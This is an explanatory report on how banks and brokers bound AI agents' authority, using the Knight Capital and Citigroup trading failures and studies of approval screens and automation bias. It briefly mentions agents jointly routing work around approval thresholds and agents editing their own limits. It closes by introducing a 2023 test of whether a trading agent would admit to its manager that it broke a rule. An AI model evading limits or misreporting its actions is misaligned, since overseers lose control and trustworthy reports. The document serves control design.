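# How financial institutions limit the authority of their AI agents: risk committees, evidence and control design

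## How financial institutions delegate authority and what changes with an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, with limited human involvement. In a bank, the goal might be to settle the week's supplier invoices, and the tools might be the accounting system, the list of approved payees and the payment system. Banks, brokers and insurers have begun to let agents take steps that move money or commit the firm. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, meaning agents that monitor, assist a person or execute narrow tasks inside a process that people run. The paper is largely conceptual, and how tight the bounds are will depend on how much authority each firm decides to hand over. Financial institutions have long decided how much authority to give employees,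 and their arrangements for agents start from that practice.

### From the board to one employee's limit

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets out the usual chain of authority in *Corporate governance* (2026). The chain starts with the board of directors, which sets the bank's risk appetite in advance. Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk that the bank will take on to meet its objectives. The board keeps it within the bank's risk capacity, which is the most risk that its capital and controls could bear. A written statement expresses the appetite in figures for earnings, capital and liquidity, and in words for matters that are hard to measure, such as reputation.

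The board's risk committee advises the board on risk appetite and monitors how management applies it. The Basel Committee wants every bank whose failure would threaten the financial system to have a risk committee, chaired by an independent director and with a majority of independent members. The risk committee receives regular reports on how much of each limit the business has used and on any breaches. Large banks usually add a committee of managers for operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems), which reports to the board's risk committee. Either committee may approve a particular limit, depending on the bank.

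The chief risk officer turns the board's risk appetite statement into limits, each of which allocates part of the total risk the board accepts to a business line, a legal entity or a type of risk. In its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, asked firms to make these limits specific and measurable and to consider how risks in different parts of the firm compound.

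Managers then divide their share of authority among staff. Suppose a loan officer may approve a business loan of up to $250,000 alone. A loan of $600,000 also needs a senior credit officer's signature, and one of $3 million goes to a committee. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes tiered limits like these. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, recommends no single arrangement. An officer deciding alone is quick and clearly accountable, but the bank suffers if that officer's ethics or knowledge fall short. Committees pool their members' knowledge but are somewhat slower and less accountable.

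The loan officer holds delegated authority, which is the power to commit the firm's or a client's money, passed down from the board within stated limits. The Basel Committee says a board may delegate its functions "though not its responsibilities", and the board may dismiss senior managers who act outside the risk appetite. Each activity therefore needs a named accountable executive, the senior manager who answers for it no matter who performs the steps.

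Two further controls limit the officer. Separation of duties keeps the person who approves a loan from paying out the money or making the accounting entries. Those tasks belong to staff who work outside the lending department and do not report to its managers, so an officer who invented a borrower would still need someone elsewhere in the bank to release the funds. Dual approval requires two people to complete the same step, as when one clerk enters a payment and another releases it.

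Behind these controls is a division of the whole bank into what supervisors call three lines of defence:

- The business units form the first line. They take risks and own them.
- Risk management and compliance form the second line. They measure and challenge what the business does, independently of it.
- Internal audit is the third line. It examines the other two and reports to the board.

Risk management, compliance and internal audit are the control functions, and banks protect their independence. A chief risk officer is not allowed to run a business that earns revenue. Some banks let this officer veto loans but never approve them, because someone who has approved a loan would find it hard to criticise it later. A risk officer who had approved an AI agent would have the same difficulty reporting that it was failing.

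### What an agent may do and what it can reach

Software already commits banks' money. For credit cards and car loans, the OCC describes systems that sort applications into four groups: approve, decline, recommend approval and recommend decline. The recommendations generally go to a member of staff, and the bank decides the rest automatically. Management approves the criteria beforehand, so a reviewer can read them and predict what the system will do with a given application. An AI agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so its owner cannot predict them from a list of criteria and has to specify which actions the agent may take.

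That document is the agent's mandate. It states the permitted actions, amounts and counterparties, how long the agent's authority lasts and when the agent must stop. Its most important term is the level of authority, which can be illustrated by paying a supplier's invoice.

| Level of authority | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Reads the invoice and advises payment | Enters the payment and sends it |
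| Prepare | Fills in the payment instruction and saves it as a draft | Checks the draft and sends it |
| Execute after approval | Sends the payment once approval arrives | Approves or refuses |
| Execute alone | Sends the payment | Reviews records and deals with exceptions |

An agent that only prepares payments has no means of sending money. To execute them after approval, it needs credentials that give it working access to the payment system. A person still decides whether each payment should go ahead, but the approval check is then the only control preventing the agent from sending the bank's money without permission.

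A single mandate can mix levels. In The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*, Lee Wan Sie, who directs AI governance and safety at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gave the example of an agent that approves low-value transactions by itself and passes those above a threshold to a person. The threshold is an approval trigger, a stated condition under which the agent must wait for approval. A new payee or an unfamiliar country could also be a trigger.

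An agent's authority is what the firm has permitted it to do. Its access is whatever its credentials and connections let it do, whether or not the firm has permitted it. The Basel Committee treats the two as separate controls, listing clear authorities for approval separately from safeguards on the use of assets and records. Employees' access and authority often differ. A payment clerk's login may open every function of the payment system, even though the clerk may only approve payments of up to $10,000 to domestic suppliers. Training and the prospect of dismissal keep most clerks within their limits.

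An agent given the same login can make any payment that the login allows. The firm could state the $10,000 limit in the agent's prompt, the written instructions that it supplies to the model. This makes a larger payment less likely, but the agent still has the access to make one. For the limit to hold whatever the model produces, the firm has to narrow the login's permissions or have the payment system reject larger sums. Either would be a hard limit, which software enforces and the agent cannot override. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, warn that badly configured permissions could let agents alter documents or reach data without authorisation. They list possible failures and do not count how often banks have suffered them, but a login with too many rights is enough to make such failures possible.

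### Where the human model stops fitting

An employee's limit depends on facts about people that nobody bothers to write into it. The plainest is speed. Take the clerk with the $10,000 limit, and suppose that the bank compares payments with its records every evening. The most that can leave before anyone checks is

E = L × r × n × t

where L is the limit per payment, r the number of payments an hour, n the number of clerks and t the hours until the check. One clerk making five payments an hour over eight hours can send $400,000. Now put an agent in the clerk's place, running as four copies that each make 500 payments an hour. The same limit and the same evening check allow 16,000 payments and $160 million, and no single payment breaks the limit. To get back to $400,000 by lowering the limit alone, the bank would have to set it at $25.

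The figures are invented, but they show why a signing limit copied from an employee's file can offer almost no protection when applied to an agent. A cap on the total across all copies would work better, as would a check every few minutes. Lee likewise warns in The Asian Banker that many small transactions can add up to a significant exposure, and that firms may need to watch volumes and patterns as well as single amounts.

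Using copies of one agent also weakens separation of duties. Two employees can check each other because they are unlikely to make the same mistake and because collusion is risky for both. If one copy of an agent prepares a payment and another approves it, a forged invoice that misleads one may well mislead the other, because both run on the same model. The Basel Committee describes dual control as the work of two or more separate entities, "usually persons". This wording allows software to fill one of the roles but leaves open whether two copies of one model are separate enough to check each other.

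Goss and colleagues raise a related possibility, which they call "approval-threshold arbitrage". Several agents working together could arrive at a way of routing work that avoids the approval threshold, even though every step complies with policy and nobody instructed them to evade it. Goss and colleagues give no example of this. Employees who split an invoice to stay under a signing limit also avoid the threshold, so a bank that already looks for split invoices could start from those checks.

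A loan officer's authority belongs to a named person whose abilities shift slowly, but a firm can alter an agent in an afternoon by rewriting its prompt, connecting a new tool or switching the underlying model. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the FSB warned in October 2026 that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. Sometimes another company makes the change, and Goss and colleagues note that banks using other companies' agents often have little view of model updates.

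The Basel Committee asks banks to assess the risks whenever they modify a process or a technology system, and to consider whether existing limits still fit. This depends on someone recognising that an edit to a paragraph in an agent's prompt counts as a modification. Validation, the independent testing of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use, also depends on noticing changes, because its results apply only to the version tested. An agent's mandate therefore needs an end date and a list of changes that suspend it. When the mandate expires or is suspended, the firm decides again whether the agent keeps its authority, which is called reauthorisation.

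The assumption that fails most completely with an AI agent is that the threat of discipline limits risk-taking. The Basel Committee expects banks to state the consequences of breaching limits, including disciplinary action for excessive risk-taking, and expects boards to confirm that employees know them. Such a threat is valuable largely because it influences decisions that nobody reviews. An agent has no salary or career to lose, so the threat does not deter it. The firm can narrow the agent's access or use a kill switch, which halts the agent and cuts its access to other systems, but only after a person or a monitoring system has detected a problem.

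Mandatory leave has the same problem. The Basel Committee's list of traditional safeguards includes a holiday policy that keeps staff away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. A colleague does their work in the meantime and may find anything they were hiding. An agent doesn't take holidays, but a bank could switch it off for two weeks and have employees do its job, which would also show whether they still can. Lee told The Asian Banker about an organisation where employees had to go back to reconciling accounts by hand during an outage, and it was unclear whether they still had the skill.

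Agents have some advantages over people. The OCC warns that tying pay to the volume of lending can lead loan officers to compromise on quality. An agent earns no commission, but its goal can have a similar effect. Goss and colleagues imagine an agent that denies claims too aggressively in order to resolve customers' cases as fast as possible. The Basel Committee also regards automated processes as less prone to error than manual ones, though it is doubtful how far that applies to a system that chooses its own steps instead of following a fixed routine.

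A firm also cannot count on an agent to read a loosely worded rule as a colleague would. The OCC criticises lending policies that require a "reasonable" operating history without saying how many years that means. An experienced officer fills the gap by following the bank's usual practice. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB has withdrawn its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now cautions that they do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An agent's mandate therefore has to replace terms like "reasonable" with specific numbers.

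Because nothing deters the agent itself, the people around it are held accountable, above all the named executive. That executive can answer for an agent's payments only with a way to see and stop them. For each action, the firm needs a decision record, which stores the agent's inputs, the limits in force, the tool calls (the agent's commands to other software), any approval and the result. Before granting a mandate, a risk committee therefore has to know what limits the agent, what evidence shows that the limits held, and who can act on that evidence. Trading firms faced the same questions about ordinary software years before they had AI agents.

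## Knight Capital, 2012, and limits that act before an order is sent

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems made trades that no customer had asked for, for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them, so no court tested the SEC's account.

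### How the router went wrong

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. A parent order for 5,000 shares might become ten child orders of 500. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled.

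The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, and Knight did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
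4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, and without a working counter the server kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

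Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so further orders activated it there too and the problem grew.

By the end, 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order and about 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

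### Why the existing controls did not stop it

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before SMARS, in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so they passed these checks. The error arose later, in SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it.

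One price control did apply to child orders, capping their price at 9.5% beyond the best price in the market. However, it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were bound for the opening auction, as the 212 were. Even if it had covered them, it would not have limited the number of orders sent at prices within the cap.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on its 33 Account, where its systems held trades they could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The unwanted trades accumulated there. Knight's final positions, long and short combined, came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. The router kept sending orders because Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block them. Certain strategies in one trading group elsewhere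 in the firm shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight knew how to build such a connection.

Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Its main risk monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account at the opening. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know them already. Its reports also became late and inaccurate in heavy trading. The 33 Account held trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where these ones were coming from, so the orders kept going out while they investigated.

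Knight had an earlier chance to catch the fault. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the failure. That seems plausible, though anyone reading the emails would have had to understand the significance of a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier. Knight also had no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system, which is the decision a kill switch carries out.

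### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of loss. Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, was adopted in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity with no checks, a practice known as naked access. The release that adopted the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, less than a twentieth of the time Knight's router ran, the algorithm would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

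The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a pre-set credit limit for a customer or capital limit for the broker's own trading. The controls must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates, whether the problem shows in one order or in several over a short period. These are therefore hard limits, unlike a warning that a person can dismiss.

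Thresholds must also cover all of a customer's or the broker's activity combined. In the SEC's example, a customer with a total limit of $1 million trades on five exchanges. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 for each exchange, but may not raise one limit because the customer has left another unused. A check at one exchange does not have data from the other four, so the broker must treat those limits as fully used.

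The total has to include orders that are still waiting to trade. Suppose the same customer has bought $200,000 of shares, has orders for another $700,000 waiting and submits one for $150,000. A check that counted only completed trades would reach a total of $350,000 and let the order through. Adding the waiting orders brings the total to $1.05 million, and the check blocks the order.

One commenter asked the SEC to count only executions. The SEC accepted that counting every order can greatly overstate the risk of strategies that cancel most of their orders, but it kept the full count. It allowed brokers to discount waiting orders using a model of how likely they are to trade, provided that they keep checking the model's accuracy. The discount is most doubtful when the software sending the orders has broken down, which is when the limit matters most, because a model fitted to normal trading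 is a poor guide to how many of those orders will trade.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks, and only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of its own limits would be "policing itself". As an exception, a broker may assign some regulatory checks, but not the credit and capital thresholds, by written contract to another registered broker that knows the final customer better.

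The last part of the rule requires the broker to review at least once a year whether its controls work, and its chief executive to certify that they comply with the rule. Knight carried out reviews, but the SEC found that the first one mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

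In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The chief executive did not notice the drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was complying. A risk committee that relied on such a certificate would have learned what its managers believed, but little about whether the limits worked. It would have had far better evidence if its staff had sent an oversized order and checked whether the system blocked it.

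The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The rule remains in force. SEC staff interpreted it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), but this guidance did not amend it. The SEC described the same duties to control, review and certify in *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025). On 8 July 2026, *Rules Relating to Over-the-Counter Markets* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated but unofficial online version of the Code of Federal Regulations, still listed the rule under its original title. The wording may still have changed slightly.

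The 2025 notice also estimates that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year and $20,500 on hardware and software to comply, for an industry total of about $46 million. Knight lost ten times as much in one morning. The estimate excludes the cost of legitimate orders that the controls block by mistake, so the true cost is higher.

A hard limit can still be poorly chosen or poorly managed. *Market Access Rule*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, lists recent failings at firms. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or could not show why they had chosen them. Others raised limits during the day without adequate procedures for approving the increase and later reversing it. Firms also relied on several controls without considering them together, or let an exchange choose their thresholds. FINRA does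 not report how often it found each failing. It recommends regularly testing whether hard blocks trigger.

### Where a limit sits and what it counts

Knight's experience suggests that a limit on an automated system works only if it sits between the system and the market and counts the system's total exposure. Even a strict check on orders entering SMARS would have missed the problem, because those were 212 ordinary customer orders. PMON received its information only after the trades had happened. The unwanted orders could be stopped only as they left the router, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate controls there.

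A limit applied before orders were sent could still have failed if it checked only one order at a time. The average trade was for about 100 shares, and a cap on order size that allowed normal business would have let orders that small through. A cap on the total value of the positions would have stopped them. If the positions grew evenly, a cap of $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds and a cap of $1 billion after nearly seven minutes.

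A firm that handles a tenth of the market needs a high overall cap to avoid blocking its own legitimate trading. It therefore also needs tighter caps on particular accounts and systems, which the rule requires where appropriate. A $2 million limit on the 33 Account, connected to the router, would have stopped the orders long before any sensible firm-wide cap.

The limit should also be separate from the software it restrains. Power Peg's original limit, the counter, was part of the router's code, and a change to that code in 2005 disabled it without anyone noticing. The change would not have affected a separate program that compared shares ordered with shares sent.

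### How far the lesson applies to AI agents

For an agent that makes payments, the equivalent limit sits between the agent and the payment system. A cap on the total across all copies of the agent should also count payments still waiting to go out. SMARS sent orders to many venues, and an agent may also have several ways to spend money, such as bank transfers, company cards and a supplier's ordering website. If one program cannot monitor them all, the firm can divide the cap among them, as the SEC lets brokers do with exchanges.

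The reasoning behind the exclusive control requirement also applies to AI agents. An agent that could edit its own limit would be like the customers the SEC did not trust to set theirs. Letting the team that runs the agent or the company that supplies the model edit the limit would create the same problem, because both have reasons to want fewer interruptions. Firms also need to know which version each copy of an agent is running, since missing an update to one copy would repeat Knight's mistake with the eighth server.

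The comparison with AI agents is weaker on testing, because Knight's software was deterministic, so the same code given the same order did the same thing every time. When staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, those servers developed the same fault as the eighth. The SEC could therefore say with some confidence that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the problem.

An AI agent can respond differently to the same request, so passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for an order router. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without an error, its owner can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, and only if the tests resemble the real work. At 500 payments an hour, a 1% error rate would mean about five wrong payments an hour. A hard limit is more valuable for an agent than for a router because it holds even when nobody can predict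 what the agent will do.

Knight's error was also easy to recognise by its volume. An agent deceived by a forged invoice might make only a few payments, all of normal size and well within every limit. A cap would restrict the loss but would not reveal the fraud. The market access rule has the same gap, and brokers look for fraud and manipulation through surveillance that can happen after the trade.

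Orders are also unusually easy to cap. Each has a price and a quantity, so software can multiply them and compare the result with a threshold. A bank can cap a loan's size too, but an agent negotiating the loan could accept weaker collateral or drop a condition that protects the bank, which would raise the bank's expected loss without changing the loan's size. The bank could write the permitted terms into software, but it would have to think of every term that matters.

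Financial advice is harder still to limit, because giving it commits no money, and the harm depends on the client's circumstances and what the client then does. A firm can restrict which products an agent discusses and with how many clients, but a threshold can't show whether the advice suited the client, so someone has to read it, either before it goes out or afterwards from a record.

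## Citigroup, 2022, and warnings that a person can dismiss

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London broker, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Unlike Knight, the broker had limits that applied before its orders reached the market. Most of the warnings the order triggered came from soft limits, which a trader can dismiss, and this trader dismissed them all with one click.

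Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether large firms are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the trade minute by minute, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes four years of earlier problems with the broker's controls.

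### From $58 million to $444 billion

The broker had taken a client's order to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling a basket of European shares. One of the tools for building baskets was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. The system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of the index, and the trader entered 58 million in the box for units, each of which was worth more than $7,600.

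The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. A data feed had failed, the system had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
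| Stopped by hard limits in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

The broker sold so little of the $189 billion in 14 minutes mainly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that splits orders into small pieces and trades them over the whole day. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first trades. The broker lost $48 million on the incident. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

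### Which limits were hard and which were soft

The order management system had two hard limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares, and both applied to each stock separately. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. In the basket the trader intended, the average would have been about $166,000.

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, only a soft limit of $100 million. Each order in the basket also had soft limits of $50 million and 30% of the stock's average daily trading. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total since 2013, and at its 2022 setting of $4 billion it would have cancelled the whole basket.

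The system put all 711 warnings into a single pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five of the warnings were for hard limits and the rest were for soft ones. The warning about the basket's total value, or "wave notional", was at the bottom and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down.

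The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second window. It showed the total as about $196 billion, some 3,400 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked OK. The volume of warnings may explain the first click, but this window was short and its figure was correct, so habit is a likelier explanation for the second. In November 2020, another hedging order from the same desk had gone wrong after a trader closed the same pop-up, which that trader said appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate.

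### Why the monitoring teams were slow

The electronic trading system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the order. That desk, which usually monitored clients' orders, was soon busy with clients asking why the market had fallen. It telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out. The alerts on its own monitoring system could have led it to the trader responsible, but the desk did not raise them with anyone.

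Another team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. The system generated 234 alerts when it suspended orders for being sent too fast, but the team's software filtered out 226 of them. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

The trader was the first to find the mistake, when a risk screen showed at 09:07 that the desk had sold $800 million more than it had bought. The trader had expected it to have bought over $1 billion more than it had sold. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. The risk screen exposed the mistake when the alerts had not, because the trader knew what figure it should show.

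### Why firms keep some limits soft

Making every soft limit hard would have caused other problems, because a hard limit of $100 million could have blocked legitimate hedges. The client's order that morning gave the broker an exposure of about $1.1 billion, more than ten times the soft limit on a basket.

Blocking a legitimate trade can also lose money. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company to the same broker through a matched purchase and sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two but sent only the first part before the closing auction ended, and they noticed too late that the sale had been rejected. The lone purchase pushed up the price, and the broker lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Poor handling of the rejection caused most of the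 loss, but the episode shows how a hard limit can lead to one half of a linked transaction going through without the other.

Pressure to avoid such interruptions tends to loosen limits. When markets became volatile in March 2020, the broker raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident, when the broker restored the 5% threshold. A limit is also soft in effect if the trader can edit it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that equity derivatives traders had made about 985 changes to the maximum size in an automated quoting system without the required approval, 31 of them increases.

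Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had imposed a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is about 70 times the basket the trader intended, so it would still allow a basket ten times too large. A person reading a soft warning has to catch errors of that size.

An AI agent should not be able to dismiss its own warnings, for the same reason that it should not be able to edit its own limits. The firm has to send the warning to a person instead, which turns the soft limit into an approval trigger.

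### How much a person's approval proves

Anyone checking the log of the Citigroup trade would find that a person had agreed to it twice. An approval is good evidence that an action was sound only if the approver would probably have refused an unsound one. An approver who faces 711 warnings, or a warning with no figure in it, is unlikely to do that, and an alert that arrives after the shares have been sold is too late for anyone to refuse the sale.

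The trader also believed one wrong figure over several correct ones. This resembles automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people catch errors in suggestions labelled as AI-generated. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. They had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

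Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.

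Bank staff checking their own firm's payments might do better than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

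Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens for AI agents. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to review 12 requests, half of which broke a rule that the agent's user had set. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asked to send the auditor report.csv, a harmless-sounding file that contained the raw invoice data.

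| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

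Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

Suppose, more realistically, that an agent makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are unsafe. At these rates, approvers who saw the short description would let through 55 unsafe requests and refuse 825 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would let through about 24 unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. The screen would therefore prevent about 31 unsafe approvals but add nearly 600 wrongful refusals, which might be worthwhile for large payments but not for small ones.

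The calculation probably overstates how well all four screens would work in a bank. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas a bank's approver might see one unsafe request in a hundred or fewer and stop checking. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, an expert named Hall warns that reviewers stop paying attention when a system is nearly always right. People may also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and computer files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Incident reports can't be used to measure how often approval works, but these suggest that a firm should ask for it sparingly.

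### What an approval screen should show

Suppose an agent requests a £48,000 payment to a printing company, and the firm requires approval for payments above £10,000. The approval screen should first compare the amount with the last 12 payments to this supplier, which were between £3,900 and £5,200. Citigroup's confirmation window showed the right total but nothing to compare it with. If the system cannot calculate the comparison, it should hold the payment, because a blank or a substituted number could reassure the approver, as the −58,000,000 did.

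The screen should then show which limit the payment exceeds and by how much. If one mistake breaks several limits, the screen should show the most serious breach first and can group the others beneath it. All 711 of Citigroup's warnings resulted from one number entered in the wrong box, and nearly all of them were about individual orders.

The approver also needs the reason for the payment, with links to the invoice and the purchase order. Both the reason and the links should come from the firm's own records, since an agent misled by a forged invoice would give a misleading explanation. Hossain and colleagues likewise built their consequence screen from a separate log of the agent's actions and quoted the user's rule word for word. If the supplier's bank details changed last week, the screen should show this, because an approver who sees only a familiar name and an invoice number is unlikely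 to notice. Firms can also encourage approvers to question what they see. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

Finally, the approver should know what happens after a refusal. The invoice may not be due for three weeks, and refusing it may only send it to the accounts team. Without that information, approving can look like the only way to keep work moving. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving, given how Beck and colleagues' participants responded to extra work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners grant agents permissions, suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be reversed, and add stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it cannot.

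The approval should cover only the payment on the screen, so any later change to the amount or the account requires a new approval. The decision record should keep a copy of the screen as the approver saw it. Without that copy, an auditor would know that someone clicked OK but not whether they had a fair chance of spotting the problem.

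## Two experiments in which AI agents handled money

An approver who reads an agent's reason for a payment has to trust that it is the real reason. In 2023, three researchers tested whether a trading agent would admit to its manager that it had broken a rule. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put an agent in charge of a small shop and then made another agent its manager. The first experiment is relevant to how far an approver can rely on an agent's explanation, and the second to whether one agent can supervise another.

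### The insider-trading simulation of 2023

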